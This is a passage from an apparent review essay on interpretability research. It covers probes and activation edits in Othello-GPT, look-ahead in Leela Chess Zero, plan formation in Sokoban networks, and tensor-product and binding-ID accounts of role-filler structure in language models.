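| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

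So the model learns to group numbers by last digit partly from the surrounding words and partly from nearby numbers. The training algorithm also matters. Replacing Muon with AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1 but raised the score of Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, from 76.7 to 80.1.

Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including studies by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for inferring too much from peaks. The criticism is fair to arguments based on peaks alone, but both of those studies also removed frequencies and found that the network needed them. It applies more directly to the agreement on 63 frequencies, which networks could share because people often write round numbers. Still, the stronger property seems to be common in large models. In existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes identified remainders after division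 by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly.

Models can also learn the grouping from addition alone, depending on how the tokenizer divides numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, with up to three digits per token, the models learned it in every run. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, possibly with a carry, so the model has to do modular addition. When every number fit in one token, the task didn't require remainders. The waves then varied with the random initialization and the training algorithm, and the probes stayed near chance.

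The periods depend on the number base. Models that learned addition in base 15 grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, whose only prime factor is 2, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed.

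## Othello, chess and Sokoban networks: heuristics or look-ahead

Board games have exact rules, so researchers can compute the correct position after every move, and in many positions they also know the best way to continue. They can therefore test claims that a network tracks the board or looks several moves ahead by checking each intermediate result against the right answer. Games also have far too many positions to store in a lookup table, and playing them well seems to require planning.

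### A board reconstructed from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares at the other end of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

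They also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal when it was tested on games it couldn't have memorized. The network therefore wasn't just recalling memorized sequences, but it could still have been using local rules, because the same small arrangements of discs also occur after other openings.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

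They then tested whether the network uses this board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They usually were, even when no legal game could lead to that board.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network by changing the probe's labels. The new labels marked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

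| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, then

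colour = m·t

A linear probe can't multiply, so it can't work out the colour even if it reads m and t perfectly. The nonlinear probe could learn the multiplication, so it was computing something that the network may never compute. The network's own labels also suit its task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

This shows how a probe built on the experimenter's categories can miss the ones the network uses. The network's representation of the board looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis under the first set of labels, but became one of the best examples in its favour under the second.

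The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream. They then counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 such errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, about as good as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

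This is good evidence for part of what an internal language requires. Researchers can change how the network encodes one square without changing the others, and the network handles the new combination. People can also translate the code easily. But the code has little grammar, because each square has its own fixed directions and no symbol moves from one role to another.

Later work has mostly supported these results. A probe might do well simply because most of the board can be guessed from the list of moves. To address this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with baselines that never compute flips. The most detailed baseline uses who played on each square and when, which gives the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. The paper concludes that the claim of an internal board holds most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports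 that linear probes with these labels also work on networks trained on variants of the rules.

### Many local rules for one board

Othello-GPT can't track a whole game as people do, by updating the board after each move, because each update depends on the previous one and the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. According to a comment on a 2024 interim report, a layer that has computed the board after one move can't use that result to compute the board after the next. The network has to combine information from many moves at once, using partly computed boards.

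The report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the network does this with many independent local rules. One rule applies when someone plays A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, as if A4 had just captured along the row. But it doesn't check the colours of B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when there was no capture. In those cases, the network gets the squares right only in later layers.

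The report has more systematic evidence about how the network finds legal moves. A move is legal if a line runs from the empty square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The report treats each neuron as a detector that is on when its activity exceeds a threshold, and scores it with F1, which is 1 if the detector is on in exactly the right positions. It found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2% of all patterns. The coverage was 90.6% when the F1 only had to be above 0.9 and the patterns could be for more than one move.

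Switching off these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%. The effect was specific to that move, since the probabilities for other squares changed by 0.03%, but it is too small to show that any one neuron is essential. Switching off such neurons in the last layer raised the probability by 15%. The report suggests that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, because all legal moves were equally likely in training.

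It also allows that the network may have learned a compact algorithm alongside these rules. The network is probably larger than Othello requires, so it had room for many special cases that a smaller one might have had to compress. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees to automate the search for such neurons.

A network can have both an accurate board and a collection of heuristics, because the heuristics are a way of computing the board. Suppose three rules each push C4 one unit towards "yours", and a fourth wrongly pushes it one unit towards "mine". The probe measures the total, which is still two units towards "yours". The neurons that detect legal moves can then use the board without repeating the earlier rules' calculations.

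However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in end games, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

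### Later moves in a chess network

Othello-GPT needs only the present board, whereas a good chess player also considers possible future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied the network without the search program. It chooses a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activation for one square.

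Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning line. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players'.

If Leela considers the rook move before choosing the knight move, the activation for h4 should matter even though neither of the first two moves involves that square. To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, in ways that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activation for one square with the one from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the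 probability of the right move.

In layer 10, replacing the activation for the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the target of the first or third move, the largest effect averaged only 0.55.

They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect. Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60%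 of the puzzles they tested. This suggests that Leela uses information about what the piece could do after the third move.

A probe that compared the activation for the first move's target square with the activations for other squares identified the third move's target 92% of the time. The same kind of probe did so only 15% of the time on a network with random weights.

These experiments are strong evidence that information about a later move influences Leela's choice of the first move. They don't show how Leela finds the later move. It might work out the consequences of each candidate move, or it might recognize familiar combinations, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a mating rook move. The results also come from difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were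 weaker in the other puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues define *search* as comparing different lines of play, but they didn't test whether Leela does this. Cruz (2025) tested it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares for one line often made Leela choose the other, so it seems to represent more than one possibility. Cruz also found effects of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh, which may be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

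However, the mechanism depended on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move. Other heads mattered more when all three moves went to the same square, and in some types of puzzle no single head had a strong effect. This looks more like a set of specialized mechanisms than one search procedure, although Cruz suggests that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

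### When caution overrides the right move

Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The paper collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues.

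The look-ahead mechanism still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But in 68% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one that neither captured a piece nor gave check. In 97% of them, Leela's separate output for estimating the chance of winning rated the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela chose.

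The researchers suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safety that overrides the right move in these unusual positions. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of puzzles, the same shift also let Leela solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The shift therefore does more than uncover solutions that Leela had already found. It also makes Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice.

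Still, in many forgotten puzzles a heuristic seems to override look-ahead. One network can evidently contain both, so finding an algorithm inside it isn't enough to predict its behaviour.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Researchers usually study Sokoban with a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that keeps its internal state from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each action, and each run is called a *tick*. Training rewards the network for solving levels but doesn't give it a planner or a model of how the game works.

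A DRC solves more levels if it can run longer before its first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better on the network's activations than on the raw picture of the level. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

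The routes developed over several ticks, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the plans became better predictions of its later moves. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions.

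To test whether the network acts on its plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and marked only the first square of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along it 80.6% of the time. With random directions, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself, so the intervention changed its plan and not just a single action.

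Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC. Its state consists of 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction of movement. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. They labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%.

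Small sets of weights, called *kernels*, extend the paths. A DRC is convolutional, meaning it applies the same kernels at every square. Suppose a box is in column 1 and its target is in column 5 of the same row. The network first activates "right" near the box and near the target, say in columns 1 and 4. The kernels then complete the route by extending the path forward to column 2 and backward to column 3. Other kernels turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

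Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes from a box are possible, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

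The mechanism also explains why the network usually chooses shorter routes, since their two ends meet sooner. The activations don't appear to record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the network choose the longer of two routes. They also found path-extension kernels in four other DRCs with different random starts.

They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. There is good evidence that the network searches, but it is less clear that the path activations measure how good a plan is.

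### The heuristics hypothesis

Some interpretability researchers think that simple learned rules, rather than features, should be the basic unit of analysis for neural networks in general. A typical rule in Othello would be "if B4 is yours and C4 is mine, raise the score for A4". On this view, networks generalize by combining rules in ways that didn't occur in training. The hypothesis allows for planning, as long as it is made of simple rules.

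Othello-GPT fits this description well, as do the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. But the evidence is probably somewhat biased, because a rule in a single neuron is much easier to find than an operation spread over many. The hypothesis is also hard to refute in its broadest form, because we can describe any computation as a collection of rules if we use enough of them, just as we can describe any network with a linear last layer as a sum of functions.

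The Sokoban network partly supports the hypothesis. Each kernel is a simple local rule, such as "if the path goes right here, extend it to the next square". But the network applies these rules repeatedly to their own results, which turns them into a search. We couldn't learn from the rules alone that the network benefits from extra ticks, or that it chooses whichever route connects first. In chess, the specialized heads favour the hypothesis, but we don't know enough about how they work to say whether they carry out a more general procedure.

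If the same part of a network handles many cases, that suggests the network uses a general procedure rather than a large set of rules. A few lines of code can generate all 1,036 Othello patterns. Each pattern consists of an empty square and one of the player's own discs on the same row, column or diagonal, with at least one square between them. Counting both orders, there are 336 patterns along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals. Othello-GPT seems to have learned most of these separately, with different neurons for different squares. The DRC uses the same kernels everywhere, but its designers built this sharing into the architecture, so it isn't a result of training.

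Another test would be to train an Othello network only on games in which one of the 1,036 patterns never occurs, then test it on that pattern. The network should fail if it has a separate rule for each pattern and succeed if it has a general rule. Leaving out games that start with C5 doesn't test this, because it removes an opening rather than a pattern.

Larger problems can also distinguish heuristics from look-ahead. A fixed list of routes for small levels would be useless in a much bigger maze, whereas a procedure that extends paths should still work if it runs for long enough. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC only on 10 × 10 levels, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extension kernels by 1.4 to keep long paths stable. This is only one level, and they had to modify the network, but the modification followed directly from their account of the procedure.

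It would be useful to test Leela on tactical combinations unlike any in its training games. The exact positions in the forgotten puzzles probably weren't in those games, but similar combinations may well have been. If the heads that carry information about later moves also did so for unfamiliar combinations, it would be much harder to explain Leela's look-ahead as a memorized list.

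## Role-filler structure: whether activations combine parts as a sentence does

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board has reusable parts, but they never change roles. By contrast, the word "dogs" can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next, and a reader has to treat it as the same word in both. An internal language would need parts that can change roles like this.

### The language of thought

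The *language of thought* hypothesis holds that at least some thinking uses internal representations that work like a language. In the best-known version, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave in 1975, this language is distinct from natural languages such as English, and the mind processes it much as a digital computer processes code. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) says that such a language must at least have parts that work as subjects and predicates, that these parts must combine into simple sentences, and that simple sentences must combine into complex ones.

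In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the hypothesis to challenge neural networks. They started from *systematicity*, the fact that nearly anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They proposed that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that mental processes are sensitive to those positions. They accepted that a neural network could implement a system of symbols, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would just be the hardware. They doubted that a network without structured symbols could be systematic.

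The difficulty of a systematicity test depends on what is new in the test sentences. Suppose a network has learned from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim". "Mary loves John" is then a new sentence, but the network has already seen Mary as subject and John as object. In 1994, Hadley called success on such sentences *weak* systematicity. *Strong* systematicity requires handling words in positions where they never appeared in training, including inside embedded clauses.

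*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas most benchmarks measure behaviour. One benchmark, SCAN, asks networks to turn commands like "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Other researchers have argued that networks can do well on it with simple tricks and no structured representations. A network can also do badly despite having structured representations, if a later component can't use them. We therefore have to look at a network's activations to find out whether its representations are structured.

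### Binding words to positions

The sum of the word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call the task of recording which word goes with which position the *binding problem*.

A network could represent each combination of word and role, such as cats-as-subject or cats-as-object, with its own vector. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, but the network would have to learn a vector for every word in every role, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects.

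In 1987, Paul Smolensky introduced a more economical scheme, *tensor product representations*. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, we multiply each entry of f by each entry of r, which gives a table of numbers called the tensor product, f⊗r. We then add the tables for all the pairs.

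For example, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Dogs as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum for "cats chase dogs"** | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs as subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Cats as object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Sum for "dogs chase cats"** | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

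The sum of the two word vectors is (4, 3) in both cases, but the tables differ. We can also recover the words from a table, which Smolensky calls *unbinding*. To find the subject of the first sentence, we take the dot product of each row with the subject vector (1, 1) and divide by 2, the dot product of that vector with itself. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. This method works because the two role vectors are perpendicular, but exact unbinding is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

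Nobody builds tensor products into ordinary networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks learn something equivalent anyway. Smolensky is one of the researchers. Since an activation is a list rather than a table, they add a matrix W and constants b, which turn the table into a list of the right length and can stretch or rotate it:

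activation = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

We can apply W to each product separately, so this is still a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role. A layer that fits the formula therefore also has a basis description. The language description adds that the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object come from the same vector for cats.

The formula makes predictions that a network could easily violate. Take lists of letters, with roles that count from the left, and write Q:1 for the contribution of Q in first place. Then

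TPR(QMZ) = Q:1 + M:2 + Z:3 + b

TPR(QS) = Q:1 + S:2 + b

TPR(VS) = V:1 + S:2 + b

If we subtract the second line from the first and add the third, Q:1, S:2 and one b cancel:

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = V:1 + M:2 + Z:3 + b = TPR(VMZ)

If roles are positions counted from the right, the equation generally fails. Q is third from the right in QMZ but second in QS, so its two contributions don't cancel.

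### Imitating a network with a formula

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, tests whether such a formula can replace part of a network. Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turns each list into 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from them.

The researchers first choose the fillers and roles. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they give the formula's output to the network's own decoder and count how often it produces the whole list correctly.

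They tried five kinds of role for the letters: position from the left, position from the right, both positions together, the two neighbouring letters, and a single role for all letters, which amounts to a plain sum. The formula worked almost perfectly with both positions together. Its lowest accuracy across ten copies of the network, trained from different random starts, was 99.98%. Position from the right did nearly as well and position from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. The plain sum also did badly.

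They repeated this with three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving letters) and four architectures. The two-sided scheme, which uses both positions, averaged 97.3% accuracy in one of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the other eleven. Having more roles to adjust doesn't explain this success, because the neighbour scheme has 729 roles to the two-sided scheme's 21 and did worse every time. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order, and there the plain sum worked fairly well. So networks seem to encode order mainly when the task needs it.

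But a good fit doesn't show which roles a network uses. A formula whose roles combine position from the left with position from the right can also fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula still works if position from the right has no effect. McCoy and colleagues could have removed parts of the formula until it stopped working, but they aimed only to find some role-filler formula that fits. The method also can't identify exactly how the network binds fillers to roles, since the other major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula.

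### What a full stop contains

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so no single vector obviously represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might, since the full stop is the first token after all the words. They tested this in seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

They trained new decoders to write out the preceding text from the activation for the full stop. The decoders were perfect on simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". The decoders usually reproduced over 85% of noun lists and over 50% of more complex sentences word for word. The activation therefore contains a lot of information about the words and their arrangement.

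When the researchers replaced this activation with the output of a formula that used the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders remained perfect on simple sentences. But in those sentences the subject is always the second word, so grammatical roles and word positions give the same information. In the complex sentences, they give different information. For example, in "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", "sailor" is the ninth word from the left and the fourth from the right, and its grammatical role is subject of the clause that starts with "after".

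Roles based on position fitted much better than grammatical ones. This could have been because the decoders were trained to write the words in order, so the researchers trained other decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Positional roles still fitted better. The activations at the full stop therefore contain a structured record of the sentence, but mostly of its word order. The new decoders may have learned to derive the grammar from that order.

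These decoders also aren't part of the language models, so their success doesn't show that the models use what the full stop contains.

Oddly, the decoders often did better with the formula's imitation than with the real activation. For complex sentences and the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, they got 96% right with the imitation and 71% with the real activation. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model has a noisy version of the role-filler structure and the formula provides a clean one. That seems plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's activation has partly lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much structure the model has.

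### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses such a structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS-20b and then let the model produce the answer. They used six tasks: short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of Python, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the activations at every layer for every input token except those in the parts of the prompt that were the same for every problem.

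For each task, they wrote a procedure that assigns roles to tokens, such as "adjective that describes the object" or "second letter in list x". In the scheme that worked best, the activation for each token contains that token and all earlier ones, and the role of each contained token combines its own position with the position of the token whose activation contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" has one role in its own activation and another in the activation for "helped".

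Without any replacement, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passive sentences right, and over 96% on each of the other tasks. With the formula in place, its average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The task-specific roles did better than word positions in all six tasks. They also did better than formulas in which each activation contains only its own token, so the activations seem to combine several words.

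The formula adds a separate contribution for each number in an arithmetic expression, so it has no term for an intermediate result like −6 × 3. Because the model still gets the answers right, it must be able to do the multiplication afterwards. DISCOVER describes the inputs to that calculation but doesn't show which strategy the model uses.

The researchers then changed one part of a structure at a time. To change a word's role, they subtracted the formula's vector for the word in its old role and added the one for its new role. In the present-tense task, for example, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists". This edit succeeds if GPT-OSS answers as though the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table gives some of the success rates.

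| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Across 31 types of edit, the average was 90.3%. The edits could have worked by shifting words along the sentence regardless of grammar, so the researchers tested this separately for the passive and present-tense tasks. Edits that followed the sentence's structure usually worked, while those that followed only word order usually failed.

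They also tried changing only the activations of the edited words. This was nearly as effective as the full edit for replacing one word or number with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word, and its role both there and across the tokens that follow.

This is much better evidence for an internal grammar than the full stops are. But in every task, the researchers wrote the problems from templates and knew which roles to look for. In ordinary text, nobody could list the right roles in advance, and a method that found them automatically would have many of the same problems as sparse dictionaries.

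### Combinations the formula has never seen

A formula of this kind can fit well without any real binding. If W is large enough, it can give every word-role pair its own arbitrary vector. The formula is then just a list of pairs, in which cats-as-subject has nothing in common with cats-as-object.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they trained the formula. For example, they left out every list with C in third place, then tested the formula on such lists. The formula can predict the missing vector from C in other places and other letters in third place if the network binds letters to places in a regular way, but not if the network has an arbitrary vector for each pair.

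They compared the results with a generous estimate of what guessing could achieve, which assumes the guesser knows which letters are in the list and where those in familiar pairs go. If three pairs are unfamiliar, the three remaining letters can be arranged in six ways, so the guesser would be right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

When examples contained several unfamiliar pairs, the formula did much better than this estimate for the full stops in all seven language models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, five of the six. Among the small letter networks, it clearly beat the estimate for all but the transformer that interleaved letters. The researchers also tried the test on artificial networks whose binding they knew, and it separated those with regular binding from those without.

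This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the parts keep their identity when they change roles. It doesn't show that the networks themselves can handle new combinations, because only the formula was trained without those pairs. Other networks have often done badly with new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object, so they lacked strong systematicity.

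McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks might develop regular representations only for the combinations they encounter. They compare this to word2vec, an older method that learns a separate vector for each word. The vector for "queen" is supposed to be close to king − man + woman, but it would have been arbitrary if "queen" had never appeared in the training text. Representations can therefore be regular even if the network can't extend them to new combinations. Such regularity is weaker than the property Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

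### Binding with tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a simpler kind of binding. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. It can't have learned this connection in training, so it must be in the activations.

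They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a *binding ID*, to each name and country:

activation for the kth name = vector for the name + name tag k

activation for the kth country = vector for the country + country tag k

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 examples. They then swapped the tags in LLaMA 30B by adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other.

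If the proposal is right, swapping the tags on the countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After this swap, accuracy measured against the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead made almost no difference.

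The tags are also partly reusable across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, the researchers removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, and tags from a task with short biographies raised it to 47%, compared with 88% for tags of the original kind.

Unlike written symbols, the tags vary continuously. Weighted combinations of tags often work as new tags, but the model confuses tags that are too close together. A tag only marks Alice and France as belonging together and doesn't indicate who does what to whom.

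Tags and tensor products may seem like rival accounts, since one adds and the other multiplies. But addition is enough here only because each name and country has its own token. If we added everything into one vector, the tags would stop working:

(cats + tag 1) + (dogs + tag 2) = (dogs + tag 1) + (cats + tag 2)

An activation that has to represent a whole sentence, like the one for a full stop, therefore needs something closer to multiplication. One model could easily use both methods in different places.

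Models don't rely on a single tagging system either. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models of two families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model binds in another way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports experiments on ten tasks and nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Looking up items by position worked well near the beginning and end of the text but became unreliable in the middle, where the models compensated with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs, so their texts had few or no items in the middle. As in arithmetic, a method that looks uniform on small problems may be one of several that work together.

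### Whether the structure does any work

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a language of thought requires. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out Fodor's digital version but supports a looser one. In that version, some of the brain's representations have part of the structure of language, but they aren't digital, and how the brain processes them depends on more than their syntax.

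McCoy and colleagues take a similar view of artificial networks. They think networks approximate symbol systems but never fully implement one, which Smolensky calls *limitivism*. One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only about 90% of the time. But an edit could also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the formula didn't fit well enough, so the failures aren't good evidence about the network.

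The experiments support the first two items on Piccinini's list better than the third, that simple sentences combine into complex ones. In a grammar, the subject of an embedded clause is a subject in the same sense as the subject of the main clause. McCoy and colleagues' formulas gave the two subjects separate labels, with no built-in connection between them. Tensor products can represent nested structures, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether networks use them that way.

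Even a complete grammar might not be enough. According to the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a step from one thought to another is an inference only if it follows a built-in rule that applies because of how the thoughts are structured. For example, the step from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G" follows a rule that works for any X, F and G. By contrast, someone who thinks of pepper after salt is following an association, which doesn't depend on how the two thoughts are structured.

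Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they only associate. They base this on the claim that we can change the steps a model takes only with the kind of methods that change associations, whereas we can change an inference by giving reasons. Finding sentence-like activations wouldn't refute them, because a system could contain sentences and still move from one to the next by association.

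The edits to GPT-OSS are more of a problem for this view. When the researchers moved "polite" to another role, the answer changed as the grammar required, even though the words were the same. The model's next step therefore depends on structure, at least when it is prompted to rewrite a sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require that a rule apply regardless of content, which these experiments do not show because they used a small vocabulary in fixed templates.

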